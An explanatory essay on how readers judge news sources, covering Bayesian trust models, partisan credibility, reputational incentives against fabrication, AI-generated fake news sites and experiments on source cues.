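The neighbour's reasoning looks sensible, but it may not help him. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested the strategy on simulated readers, each of whom received ten reports from one source about a single claim. Some readers gave the source a fixed two-thirds chance of being right. Others started with the same trust but revised it after each report, according to how well the report fitted their current beliefs. The sources ranged from always wrong to always right, and the researchers ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

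The readers who revised their trust in a source ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of the readers who never did. Merdes and colleagues got almost the same result when they adapted Bovens and Hartmann's model for the test. Neither group of readers could detect a source that always lied. They trusted it slightly at first, so its early lies shifted their beliefs. Its later lies then matched those beliefs, which made the source seem reliable.

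When the simulated readers knew how often claims of this kind were true, some of them estimated the source's reliability much better, but their beliefs about the claim became only slightly more accurate. When such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the readers relied so heavily on that fact that they practically ignored the reports.

These results count against the strategy, but they apply to a reader who has no other information. A newspaper reader sees reports on thousands of subjects and sometimes learns which outlets were right. A few such outcomes can reveal things about an outlet that no number of plausible reports could.

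The strategy can do harm in groups. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson, 2020) uses a computer model called Laputa, in which a reader can suspect a source of being systematically wrong and not just careless. If the neighbour in Laputa thinks a source is usually wrong, its report of a leak makes him more confident that there is no leak, whereas in Bovens and Hartmann's model he still moved slightly towards believing in the leak.

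In Olsson's simplest example, John and Mary hear one source repeatedly say that a claim is true. Mary initially gives the claim a probability of 0.75 and John gives it 0.25, and both think the source is probably no better than chance. The first report doesn't change their belief in the claim, because a source no better than chance provides no evidence. But the report agrees with Mary and contradicts John, so her trust in the source rises to about 0.51 and his falls to about 0.49. From the second report on, she treats what the source says as evidence for the claim, and he treats it as evidence against. After 20 reports, she is almost certain the claim is true and he is almost certain it is false.

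Olsson concludes that division can be rational and can accompany a gain in the group's accuracy. If the claim is true and John had started at 0.1, the pair's average belief in it would have risen from 0.425 to 0.5. But the average is a generous measure of accuracy here. John has gone from doubting a true claim to being sure that it is false, and the average has risen only because Mary's belief increased by more than his fell.

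In their 2024 simulations, Hahn and colleagues placed 30, 60 or 90 simulated people, all initially undecided, in networks where they could receive their own evidence and share their opinions. As before, revising trust made little difference to accuracy, but it made a network more likely to end up with some people at least 99.9 per cent sure that the claim was true and others equally sure that it was false. Sharing opinions increased the likelihood of this polarisation more than revising trust did, and larger networks polarised more often.

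In related simulations, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, found that people who talked to each other and revised their trust approached the truth faster. But when the evidence was right only 66 per cent of the time, networks with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the faster networks had become stuck, with each camp treating the other's statements as evidence for its own view.

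Researchers disagree about why the simulated groups divide. Olsson's explanation is that people judge sources by how plausible their reports seem and also allow that the sources may be biased. Critics of the Laputa model argue that its simulated people are not fully rational, because they never respond to disagreement by doubting their own ability to find things out. Olsson replies that groups divide even when nobody in them does any research, so doubts about one's own research could not prevent it. But Hahn and colleagues found that networks also divided when everyone trusted everyone else to the same fixed degree, so distrust cannot be the whole explanation. Real readers also have party loyalties, tempers and a wish to be proved right, which the simulated people lacked, so it is hard to tell how much of real readers' disagreement comes from this mechanism.

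### Giving more credence to one's own side

Many readers assign a higher *r*, the chance that a source is reliable, to sources that share their politics. Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that this is sometimes reasonable. When a reader learns that somebody supports her party, she learns that this person tends to get moral questions right by her own standards, which is a reason to give the person more credence on those questions. Rini extends the argument to facts that matter for political decisions, because a fellow partisan is also a better judge, by the reader's standards, of which facts are important.

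The argument is weakest when it is extended to facts. *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust* (Millar, 2023) cites the philosopher Alex Worsnip's objection that being good at judging which claims would be important if true does not make anyone good at judging which are true. An editor who shares the woman's politics may see at once why a poisoned river matters and still misread the company's documents.

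Another philosopher, Neil Levy, has tried to repair the argument. He says that many questions that look purely factual also involve values, so a conservative may reasonably suspect that a liberal's politics will distort their reading of the evidence on climate change. He also thinks that listeners should look for both goodwill and competence, since an expert who wishes them harm may deceive them, and that people on their own side are more likely to have goodwill towards them.

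Millar accepts that goodwill and competence both matter but denies that goodwill can make up for a large gap in competence. A conservative may think that Anthony Fauci, the best-known American government scientist during the Covid-19 pandemic, was hostile to Republicans, but still know that Fauci had the training to assess a vaccine and that the television host Tucker Carlson did not. Millar adds that a public statement reaches both parties, so Fauci could not have misled Republicans about the virus without misleading Democrats as well. This is a good argument against the fear of being singled out for deception, but a weaker one against the fear that a source will tell falsehoods its own side enjoys hearing.

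What a reader should learn from a mistake also depends on whether it came from bias or a lack of expertise. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (2025) splits the reliability of political sources into these two parts. If an outlet got the leak wrong because it dislikes chemical companies, its next story about a chemical company deserves suspicion, but its football coverage may be fine. If it got the leak wrong because its reporter cannot read a laboratory report, its next story could be wrong either for or against the company.

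Woodard argues in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?* that people often take their values from their party, rather than choosing a party because it shares their values. Millar describes an experiment that fits this view, in which Republicans were 15 per cent more likely to endorse a typically liberal policy after being told falsely that Donald Trump supported it. If a reader and a commentator both got their opinion from the same politician, their agreement is no sign that the commentator has good judgement.

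Rini's defence therefore seems sound for questions about what to care about, but much weaker for factual questions, such as whether there is solvent in the river. Another worry is that, by Bovens and Hartmann's arithmetic, a reader's trust in fellow partisans will tend to grow whether or not they are accurate, because they mostly say things she already finds likely.

### Copied reports and easy claims

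All these calculations go wrong if the reader misunderstands where a report came from. Suppose the neighbour, who has just lowered his trust in the newspaper to 0.07, sees the leak reported in a second newspaper that he had trusted equally. If its reporters worked independently, the two likelihood ratios of 9 multiply to 81. His belief in the leak should rise to 0.45, and his trust in the first newspaper should recover to 0.4, because an unreliable newspaper's report would be less likely to be confirmed. If the second newspaper copied the first, his belief should stay at 0.08 and his trust at 0.07. A reader who mistakes a copy for a confirmation therefore believes the story too readily and trusts the first newspaper too much, and that excess trust will affect how he reads its next story.

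In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013), Olsson simulated 1,000 groups whose members trusted one another, leaned very slightly towards a claim and had no access to outside evidence. After ten rounds of telling each other what they thought, virtually everyone was certain of the claim, because each member treated the others' opinions as fresh evidence.

Bovens and Hartmann's model is also too harsh on honest mistakes. A reliable source in the model never errs, so a source that asserts a claim and later denies it must be unreliable. A newspaper that prints a correction would therefore lose all credibility, while one that never admits a mistake would keep its reputation.

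In this model, a dishonest source can gain trust by reporting things the reader already believes. Suppose the woman gives a new website even odds of being reliable, and it publishes five separate stories that she already thinks are 95 per cent likely to be true. With *a* at 0.5, each story multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, and after five of them she thinks the site is 96 per cent likely to be reliable. If the site then falsely announces that the mayor is about to resign, her belief in the resignation rises from 0.1 to 0.85, whereas the same story on the site's first day would have raised it only to 0.25, as the anonymous account's did.

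Part of the problem is the value of *a*. An unreliable site can copy easy stories, so it would publish them about as often as a reliable one. If the woman sets *a* at 0.95 for these stories, each one multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

Even that will not protect her from a source that does careful, original work for years and then lies once, when it has the most to gain. In the model, each source is permanently reliable or unreliable, which leaves out sources that choose when to be honest.

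## How the risk to its reputation keeps an outlet accurate

An outlet that can choose when to be honest has to weigh what it would gain from a false story against what it would lose if readers found out. A simple model shows when the outlet does better by being honest.

Suppose an outlet earns *v* a year for as long as readers believe it. Its owner values next year's income a little less than this year's, so the model multiplies next year's income by a discount factor, *d*, which is less than 1. It multiplies the following year's income by d², and so on. A low *d* can mean that the owner is impatient or doubts that the outlet will survive. A fabricated story would bring in a one-off gain, *g*, but there is a probability *p* that somebody exposes it and all the readers leave for good. The outlet would then lose its income from next year onwards, which is worth:

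dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv ÷ (1 − d)

The outlet runs this risk with probability *p*, so honesty pays if:

g ≤ p × dv ÷ (1 − d)

For an established newspaper with *v* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.3, future income is worth 9 and the threshold is 2.7, so a fabrication would have to bring in more than 2.7 years' income to be worth the risk. A throwaway website with the same *d* and *p* but a *v* of 0.05 has a threshold of 0.135. A false story that earned 0.5 would therefore be worth the risk to the website's owner but not to the newspaper's.

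| Outlet | v | d | p | Fabrication pays if it earns more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established newspaper | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Same newspaper, close to bankruptcy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Same newspaper, on a claim that is hard to check | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Throwaway website | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| Throwaway website whose owner will soon move on | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.015 |

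So an old and respected name is a weak safeguard if the newspaper is about to close or nobody can check the claim. The newspaper's advantage also depends on the kind of lie. Each outlet's threshold is 2.7 years of its own income, so the newspaper is safer only if a fabrication would earn it less than 20 times what it would earn the website. That is plausible for a silly story that spreads on social media and earns about the same from advertising wherever it appears. But a lie meant to swing an election is worth far more in a newspaper that people believe.

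The same inequality covers carelessness if *g* is the money an outlet saves by not checking a story. It also gives the woman in Ohio a reason to trust the newspaper even if she has never checked its earlier stories. Reid thought that people tell the truth unless something tempts them to lie, and the woman can estimate how much the newspaper would gain by lying and what it would risk. If it has sold subscriptions in the valley for decades and has accused a named company that can afford lawyers, then a false story is likely to be exposed and would do the newspaper a lot of damage.

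### How much one false story costs

The model assumes that exposure drives away every reader. To measure how much trust a source loses, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, showed 1,040 Americans three or four news stories. Half thought the stories came from a news outlet, which the researchers had invented, and half thought an acquaintance had shared them on Facebook. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how reliable the source was and how likely they were to pay attention to it in future.

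Sources that followed three real stories with a false one scored 0.98 points lower than sources that stopped after the three real ones. Sources that followed three false stories with a real one gained 0.30. One false story lowered a source's score about three times as much as one real story raised it, and the result was the same for outlets and acquaintances.

Political loyalty made little difference to the penalty for a false story. In a second experiment, with 1,532 people, a source lost 0.95 points for a false story when all the stories favoured the participant's own party and 0.99 when they favoured the other party. Loyalty made more difference to recovery. After three false stories, a source that published a real one gained 0.48 points among participants whose party it favoured and a negligible 0.06 among those who supported the other party.

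These results probably overstate how readily real audiences punish an outlet. The participants had no attachment to the invented "MBI news", whereas many viewers have watched CNN or Fox News for years. They also weren't told which stories were false until the end, so they were reacting to stories that looked false. In a pre-test, people rated the false stories 2.35 for accuracy on average and the real ones 4.16. A more plausible fabrication might not have hurt the source's reputation, and a surprising true story might have hurt it as much as a lie, as happened when the neighbour in Ohio read about the leak.

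A drop of one point on a seven-point scale also doesn't mean that every reader leaves. If exposure drove away only a quarter of the newspaper's readers, its threshold would fall from 2.7 to about 0.7. Altay and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 63 per cent of Americans said they had stopped getting news from an outlet because of made-up news. This suggests that exposure can drive away many readers, though people may say they have left an outlet when they have not, or may leave one that reported accurately.

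Two further experiments tested whether people consider the risk to their reputation when they share news. On average, about two-thirds of participants said they would want at least $10 to share a false, politically neutral story. They wanted more to share it under their own name than to have an anonymous account post it. For a later set of stories, about Covid-19, 71 per cent wanted payment to share the false ones and 57 per cent to share the real ones. The payments were hypothetical, and many people evidently dislike posting any news at all. Still, the effect of anonymity is what the model predicts, because an anonymous account has almost no future income to lose.

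### Sources that build trust in order to use it

The inequality gives even a hostile source a reason to be honest most of the time. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives can be learned only from their actions. A friend tells the truth because both want the same thing, but an enemy may also tell the truth for a while, so that people come to believe him and will act on a later lie. The theory describes when such a source gains by giving up its reputation to deceive people.

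Suppose a fabrication would usually earn an outlet 0.5, but would earn 5 on the eve of an election. With a threshold of 2.7, a dishonest owner publishes accurate news all year and then invents a scandal about a candidate. An honest owner would have published the same true stories until that day, so each story has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about the owner's motives, and even a thousand of them don't help readers tell the two kinds of owner apart.

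This partly weakens Goldman's case for track records. A reader who wants to know whether a bridge is closed can still rely on the dishonest owner, because lying about it would waste a reputation that will be worth more later. A good record is least reassuring when a false story would be unusually valuable and readers have to act on it before anyone can check it, as with a scandal that breaks two days before a vote.

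### Why outlets tell readers what they expect to hear

An outlet can also damage its reputation by telling the truth. Readers who cannot check a report tend to think better of a source that agrees with them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that this gives outlets a reason to slant the news towards their readers' beliefs, even though the readers in the model want accurate news and do not enjoy agreement for its own sake.

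Bovens and Hartmann's simple model of sources illustrates the problem. Suppose most of a newspaper's readers work at a chemical plant and think there is only a 20 per cent chance that it is leaking. They think the newspaper is 80 per cent likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable paper would be equally likely to report a leak or deny one. The editor has seen the documents and is certain that the plant is leaking. If the newspaper reports the leak, the readers' trust in it falls from 80 per cent to about 62 per cent. If it denies the leak, their trust rises to about 86 per cent.

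The calculation changes if the state may soon publish tests of the river. Once the tests confirm the leak, a newspaper that reported it has a reputation of 0.89 and one that denied it has a reputation of zero. An editor who cares only about reputation therefore does better by printing the truth if the tests have more than about a 22 per cent chance of being published. This matches Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction that bias is less severe where readers receive independent evidence. They also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. A rival's report may give the first outlet's readers evidence they would otherwise lack.

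We should therefore expect outlets to slant weather forecasts and football scores very little, and reports on the causes of inflation or the conduct of a distant war much more. In the example, readers take each report at face value. More suspicious readers would trust an outlet less if it always agreed with them, but they still couldn't tell which of its reports were slanted. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that bias can arise even when it leaves everyone in the market worse off, including the outlets.

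A related problem arises among people who share news. *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) models social media users who receive likes or negative comments on what they share. It predicts that users with unreliable sources will learn to stop sharing, but also that more fake news will spread when users care about their reputation than when they care about accuracy. In both models, concern for reputation improves accuracy only as far as the audience can recognise it.

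### Newspapers as institutions that check sources

A news outlet's employees have different interests from its owner. A reporter who invents a witness may get a story on the front page, but the newspaper suffers most of the damage if someone finds out. Owners who want to protect the paper's reputation therefore need ways to check their staff.

Szegőfi and Heintz argue in *Institutions of epistemic vigilance* that some newspapers developed into organisations that check sources on their readers' behalf. They exclude newspapers that gather and distribute news without verifying it. Psychologists use "epistemic vigilance" to mean people's ability to judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits what they already know. A newsroom's reporters and editors share this work, so readers can concentrate on judging one newspaper instead of every witness, official and document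 behind its stories.

Nineteenth-century American penny papers had less reason than later newspapers to protect a reputation for accuracy. Hawkers sold them on street corners in direct competition with each other, so a sale depended on that day's headline. One paper reported that bat people lived on the Moon, and its readers enjoyed the story. In the inequality, *g* was high and a reader's future purchases were worth little.

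In 1896 the businessman Adolph Ochs invested in the New York Times and promised impartial, reliable news. He sold subscriptions and matched his rivals' price of one penny. A subscriber who caught the paper in a falsehood could cancel, so each false story put future income at risk. Circulation rose and other papers copied him. To keep their promises, newspapers sent reporters to interview several sources and name them where possible. Journalism schools began to train the reporters. The news agency Reuters barred its reporters from joining political parties. Some newspapers would not let reporters and managers share a lift, to keep commercial interests out of the news.

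Ochs's success supports the idea that accuracy can be profitable, but it is only one case. He also cut his paper's price, so it is hard to know how many readers would have paid extra for reliable news. Sensational papers also remained successful.

Szegőfi and Heintz think that the internet has undermined the arrangement. Anyone can start an outlet and copy the outward signs of a reliable one. Continuous publication leaves reporters less time to check their stories, while people who invent stories can work faster because they have nothing to check. Readers expect news to be free, which pushes outlets back towards selling attention to advertisers. On social media, careful reports and fabrications appear side by side, so readers are less likely to notice which source each came from.

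### What a distrusted outlet can still be believed about

Because *p* in the inequality varies from claim to claim, an outlet may be untrustworthy on one kind of claim and safe to believe on another. Readers who dislike an outlet may still believe some of its claims with good reason. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this attitude "bounded distrust".

In *Bounded Distrust*, Alexander, a self-described liberal who doesn't trust Fox News, imagines the channel reporting a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage. He would believe the report, and he would also believe the channel if it said police had arrested a Saudi immigrant, even though that would suit its politics. Fox News may choose and frame stories to help its side, but even its worst enemies don't accuse it of inventing a shooting or a police press conference, which would cause a much bigger scandal than slanted coverage does.

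Whether an outlet gets away with an error depends on unwritten rules about the kind of error, not on how much harm it does. Alexander assumes that Fox News, like everyone else, helped spread the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which did far more damage than one invented shooting would. Fox News survived because that kind of error was within the rules.

His example for conservatives is a Washington Post article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln was a friend and admirer of Karl Marx. Its evidence that Lincoln was almost certainly "regularly reading Marx" was that he read a newspaper that published Marx. The article mostly avoided literal falsehoods, and only a few people objected. The Post also reported that nobody had rigged the 2020 presidential election. Every major institution was examining that question, so a conservative who thought the Post often misled its readers could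 still conclude that it was unlikely to be lying about the election.

Alexander later went further in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*, arguing that outlets from the New York Times to the conspiracy site Infowars rarely make up facts and usually mislead by selecting true ones. The Times, for example, reported an Iraqi defector's account of secret weapons sites. The defector had given that account, but a later article suggested he was lying.

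The argument is less convincing for Infowars. One of its articles said that, according to the FBI, nobody had died in the shooting at Sandy Hook, a school in Connecticut. An FBI table did list no murders in the town that year, apparently because it relied on local reports and state police had handled the case. Alexander calls the article "deceptive and repugnant" but says it invented nothing. Yet one of his critics pointed out that Infowars had also called the bereaved parents actors, and a defamation case over its claims ended in a $965 million verdict. That accusation is hard to describe as a true fact taken out of context. Even if Alexander is right about most articles, a reader who accepts their conclusions will still be badly misinformed.

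The principle works best for specific statements that somebody has the means and motive to disprove. Even if the woman in Ohio thinks the newspaper is biased against industry, she can reasonably believe that the company documents exist and record a loss of solvent, because the company would gain a lot by exposing a forgery. She has less reason to believe the headline's suggestion that the plant is making the valley ill.

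Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, accepts the principle but thinks the rules are much harder to know than Alexander suggests. He is unsure where the limits are, believes they have moved in the past few years, and notes that people who feel certain about them often disagree. He also thinks the penalties have become smaller. He expects that if Fox News did invent a suspect, it would call the story a mistake and most people would forget within weeks. Sobel's problem also remains, since Mowshowitz adds that an outlet may break even a firm rule once if enough is at stake.

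In practice the two writers would believe many of the same reports. If a channel with a political reason to want a mass shooting reported one without footage, Mowshowitz would be about 95 per cent sure it had happened, instead of nearly certain. He argues that standards have fallen by giving examples, mostly from the pandemic and American elections, so it is hard to tell whether outlets have become less honest or he has become better at noticing dishonesty. He also relied on the stadium footage because he thought no channel could convincingly fake a live event. That reason is weaker now that anyone can generate video, so trust in footage depends more on the channel's fear of being exposed.

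Mowshowitz's objection matters most for readers who have never learned the rules. Alexander admits that the rules are difficult to learn and that people who can't learn them may be safer distrusting everything. That would keep them from being fooled, but they would also miss true warnings.

### What generative AI changes

Generative AI has had its clearest effect on the cost of starting an outlet, which the inequality leaves out. An owner who can replace an exposed website loses only the cost of the replacement. The throwaway site's future income was worth 0.45, so its threshold was 0.135. If a new site that earns just as much costs 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.003, and almost any profitable lie is worth telling. A newspaper's owner can't avoid the loss this way, because a paper with a new name would start without the old one's readers.

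In April 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found 49 news sites that appeared to be written mostly or entirely by AI, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 such sites and was finding another 300 to 500 a month.

The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found even more fake AI news sites. His count rose from 70 in early 2024 to over 4,000 by the middle of 2025, according to News Media Coalition's *Over 4,000 Fake AI News Sites Gaming Google Discover*. A year later he had found more than 15,000 in French alone, according to Jordaan (2026), *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them, an average of more than 25 sites each, so an operator with that many can lose one and still have the rest.

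The two counts differ partly because NewsGuard's definition is strict. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists a site only if AI produces a substantial part of its content without much human oversight, the site does not clearly say so, and an average reader could assume that people wrote it. NewsGuard also sells its data to advertisers and technology companies, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Neither count measures how many people read the sites or believe them.

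AI raises the net gain from a false story, *g*, by making the story cheaper to produce. It probably doesn't raise the revenue from each story, since more sites now compete for the same readers. Suppose an article brings in $2 from advertising. If a writer charges $20 for it, the owner loses $18. If generating it costs five cents, the owner makes $1.95, or $9,750 a month from 5,000 articles. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) describes two ways the French sites make money. Some carry links that raise other sites' search rankings, and some collect advertising revenue by getting their articles into Google Discover, a feed of suggested reading.

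Advertisers often pay for these stories without knowing it, because automated systems place their advertisements. In October 2025, an AI-written site called "News 24" falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl over the choice of half-time performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard found advertisements for AT&T, Expedia and several other large brands beside the story.

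Some owners want influence more than money. NewsGuard has linked 358 of the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Before the American elections of November 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. A site like this only has to last until election day, so its *d* is close to zero and the threat of losing future readers doesn't deter its owner.

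The effect on *p* is less clear. NewsGuard uses AI-detection software to find suspect sites, sometimes dozens in a day, and its analysts then review them. But when there are thousands of sites, critics have less time to check each one's claims, and exposure does little if the site's readers never hear about it. Established outlets still face scrutiny from rivals, lawyers and the people they write about, so AI has given them less reason than those sites to expect to get away with a fabrication.

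AI could raise or lower the value of being believed, *v*. If cheap sites take readers and advertising from an established newspaper and its *v* falls from 1 to 0.6, its threshold drops from 2.7 to about 1.6. If readers tire of unreliable sites and pay more for a name they trust, *v* and the threshold both rise. The cheap sites' own income depends on clicks, and people can click on a headline without believing it or noticing who published it.

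AI also makes it more profitable to buy a good name and exploit it. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigates Brown Brothers Media, which bought established publications and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The company said in 2025 that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month. The reporters found plagiarism, fabrication and invented authors with false credentials. In Sobel's theory, a source exploits a reputation it built itself, but Brown Brothers Media exploited reputations built by previous owners. A struggling publication is an obvious target because its name may be worth more to a buyer who plans to exploit it than to an owner who plans to protect it.

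The investigation led the company to stop publishing within two weeks, at least temporarily, according to the same reporters in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026). Most of its traffic had seemed to come from Google, which appeared to take no lasting action until the story came out. Before then, articles from *Space Daily* and *Silicon Canals*, two of the publications it had bought, often appeared at the top of Google News. A reader who remembered either site as reputable would have been right, but the people who had earned that reputation no longer ran it.

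## Which signs people use to judge a source, and how well these work

An outlet's name is worth protecting, or buying and exploiting, only if it affects what readers believe. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested whether a source's name has this effect on history students at Yale. Each student read four short articles on disputed questions of the day, each with a source named at the end. For each article, some students saw a source that most of the group trusted, and the others saw one that most didn't. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, for example, named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1 per cent had.

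The researchers counted the cases in which a student moved towards an article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. Straight after the students read the articles, this net shift was 23 per cent of cases for trusted sources and 7 per cent for distrusted ones. The submarine article produced a net shift of 36 per cent under Oppenheimer's name and none under Pravda's. But on the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist changed about as many minds as Fortune magazine. Students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, scoring 82 per cent and 84 per cent on a factual quiz about the articles.

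The main comparison includes only 61 students, because many skipped one of the three sessions. Hovland and Weiss also did not test a version without a named source, so they could not tell whether trusted names increased an article's influence or distrusted ones reduced it.

Four weeks later the difference had gone, with the net shift down to about 12 per cent for trusted sources and up to 14 per cent for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source the sleeper effect. The students thought no better of Pravda than before. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students had learned its arguments but resisted them, and that the resistance faded as they stopped connecting the arguments with the source. Among students who had at first disagreed with an article from a distrusted source, the share who could name that source fell from 93 to 55 per cent.

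Later work showed that the effect depends on certain conditions. Herbert Kelman and Hovland reported in 1953 that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available experiments and found that agreement grew over time when both the arguments and the warning about the source had made a strong impression at the start. It grew more among people who were able or motivated to think about the message, and among those who learned about the source only after reading.

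The Yale students saw the sources' names at the end. A newspaper prints its name at the top, so a reader who distrusts the paper is skeptical from the first line and less likely to be persuaded later. On social media, she may read the claim before she notices the source. Her distrust may then keep her from believing the claim that day, but not a month later, when she remembers hearing that the river is poisoned but has forgotten who told her.

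### The shortcuts readers take

Few readers know an outlet's record, so they use signs that are easier to see, such as familiarity. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who study misinformation, published two surveys in which nearly 2,000 Americans rated their trust in 20 mainstream outlets, 20 hyperpartisan sites and 20 sites that published blatantly false stories. Only about 15 per cent of participants recognised the typical hyperpartisan site, and 9 per cent the typical false-news site. Participants mostly gave low ratings to sites they had never heard of.

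Distrusting unfamiliar sites worked well because the bad sites were mostly obscure. When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from people who did not know a site, the remaining ratings were much less effective at separating good sites from bad ones. According to the journalism magazine CJR, Republicans who knew the hyperpartisan sites gave them an average trust score of 0.45, against 0.40 for mainstream news. Democrats who knew them gave them 0.38, against 0.57. CJR interprets this to mean that spending time on a site led people to misjudge it, but people who already liked what such a site publishes are also the most likely to have found it. Either way, being unfamiliar with a source is a fairly good reason for caution, though familiarity is a poor reason to trust it. This caution also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, as well as old channels with new names, like MS NOW.

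The 85-point party gaps in trust in CNN and Fox News suggest that people trust sources they agree with politically, but polls cannot separate a reader's politics from everything else that differs between the two audiences. The Yale experiment does this better because it kept the text the same. When an article came from a trusted source, 78 per cent of the students who already agreed with it called it fair, against 58 per cent of those who disagreed or had no opinion. Agreement and the source's name had effects of similar size on whether students thought the facts justified the conclusion. The share who thought so was 72 per cent among students who already agreed and saw a trusted name, and 37 per cent when both were absent. Bayes' rule implies that a reader who treats agreement as a sign of quality will sometimes be right, but this sign cannot help her find out that she is wrong.

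People also rely on what others think. Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, showed 102 people misinformation on the social network X, followed by a correction from either professional fact-checkers or ordinary users. Both kinds of correction lowered confidence in the false claims. This suggests that strangers' judgments have some influence, but with only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of correction.

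How much a source's popularity should count depends on who its audience is. Nieman Lab describes a study that combined the browsing records of 6,890 Americans with NewsGuard's ratings of 3,765 news sites. The researchers argue that a politically mixed audience should count in a site's favour. That fits Reid's point about witnesses who could not have colluded. If conservatives and liberals both keep returning to a site, shared politics is unlikely to be the reason. A large audience from one side is much less reassuring. However, readers can see how many people liked a post but hardly ever who those people were.

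People also judge a source by its appearance, or at least they did in a study published in 2003. For *How do users evaluate the credibility of Web sites?*, B. J. Fogg and colleagues had more than 2,500 people compare pairs of websites, and nearly half of the comments mentioned how a site looked. A polished design was some evidence of a serious organisation when it cost a lot of money, but it is very little evidence now that a stranger can generate one in minutes.

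Less conspicuous features may have no effect. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two experiments on labels that tell readers what type of news story they are looking at. Few readers noticed the labels, which did not change how credible people found the story. A label that explained the story type was easier to remember, but it didn't affect credibility either.

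Finally, readers consider what a source stands to gain. Hovland and Weiss cite an earlier study in which an American army film changed opinions less among viewers who thought its purpose was propaganda, but they note that suspicious people may resist any message. More recently, *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that social media users rate corrections written by other users as more helpful when the corrections cite politically unbiased sources. Because the users themselves judged what was helpful, this shows that people value impartiality when they can recognise it, but not how well they recognise it.

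### Why a publisher's name can change so little

Surveys by Pennycook and Rand suggest that the public as a whole judges outlets well. When Democrats' and Republicans' ratings were given equal weight, every mainstream outlet but one scored higher than every hyperpartisan and false site. The average ratings also had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Facebook announced in 2018 that it would let readers rate news sources, and Rand told MIT News that the approach looked promising for removing "really bad content".

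Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, found that showing people the publisher's name more clearly doesn't help them spot false stories, although it should if they know which outlets to trust. They showed 562 Americans 24 published headlines, half true and half false, laid out as Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the web address in small grey type, as on Facebook, and the rest also saw a large banner with the publisher's logo. All three groups were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what they would share. The researchers then compared the grey type with the banner again, with 1,845 people, and found no difference.

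Their explanation is that the publisher's name usually added little to what people could already tell from the headline. They asked 250 other people how much they trusted the publishers, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with how accurate the headlines seemed to people who saw no publisher. The more trusted a publisher was, the more believable its headlines tended to be.

Bayes' rule shows why an outlet's name adds little when a reader already thinks a story is likely, and much more when the story surprises her. If an outlet's reports have a likelihood ratio of 9, like those of the newspaper in Ohio, its report raises her belief in a story she thought 90 per cent likely to only about 99 per cent. A report from the same outlet raises her belief in a story she thought 10 per cent likely to 50 per cent, though the outlet is equally reliable in both cases.

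To test how a publisher's name affects belief in a headline, Dias and colleagues asked 2,007 people to rate 30 headlines and showed half of them who had published each one. Seeing the name of a distrusted site lowered belief in its plausible headlines, and seeing the name of a mainstream outlet raised belief in its implausible ones. The names hardly affected belief in the distrusted sites' implausible headlines or the mainstream outlets' plausible ones.

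So the ratings and the headline experiments are consistent. People can judge outlets fairly well when asked, but much of what they know about an outlet is already visible in the kind of stories it publishes. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* also supports this. Its participants read only the headlines and opening lines of 207 articles, and small, politically balanced groups of them agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

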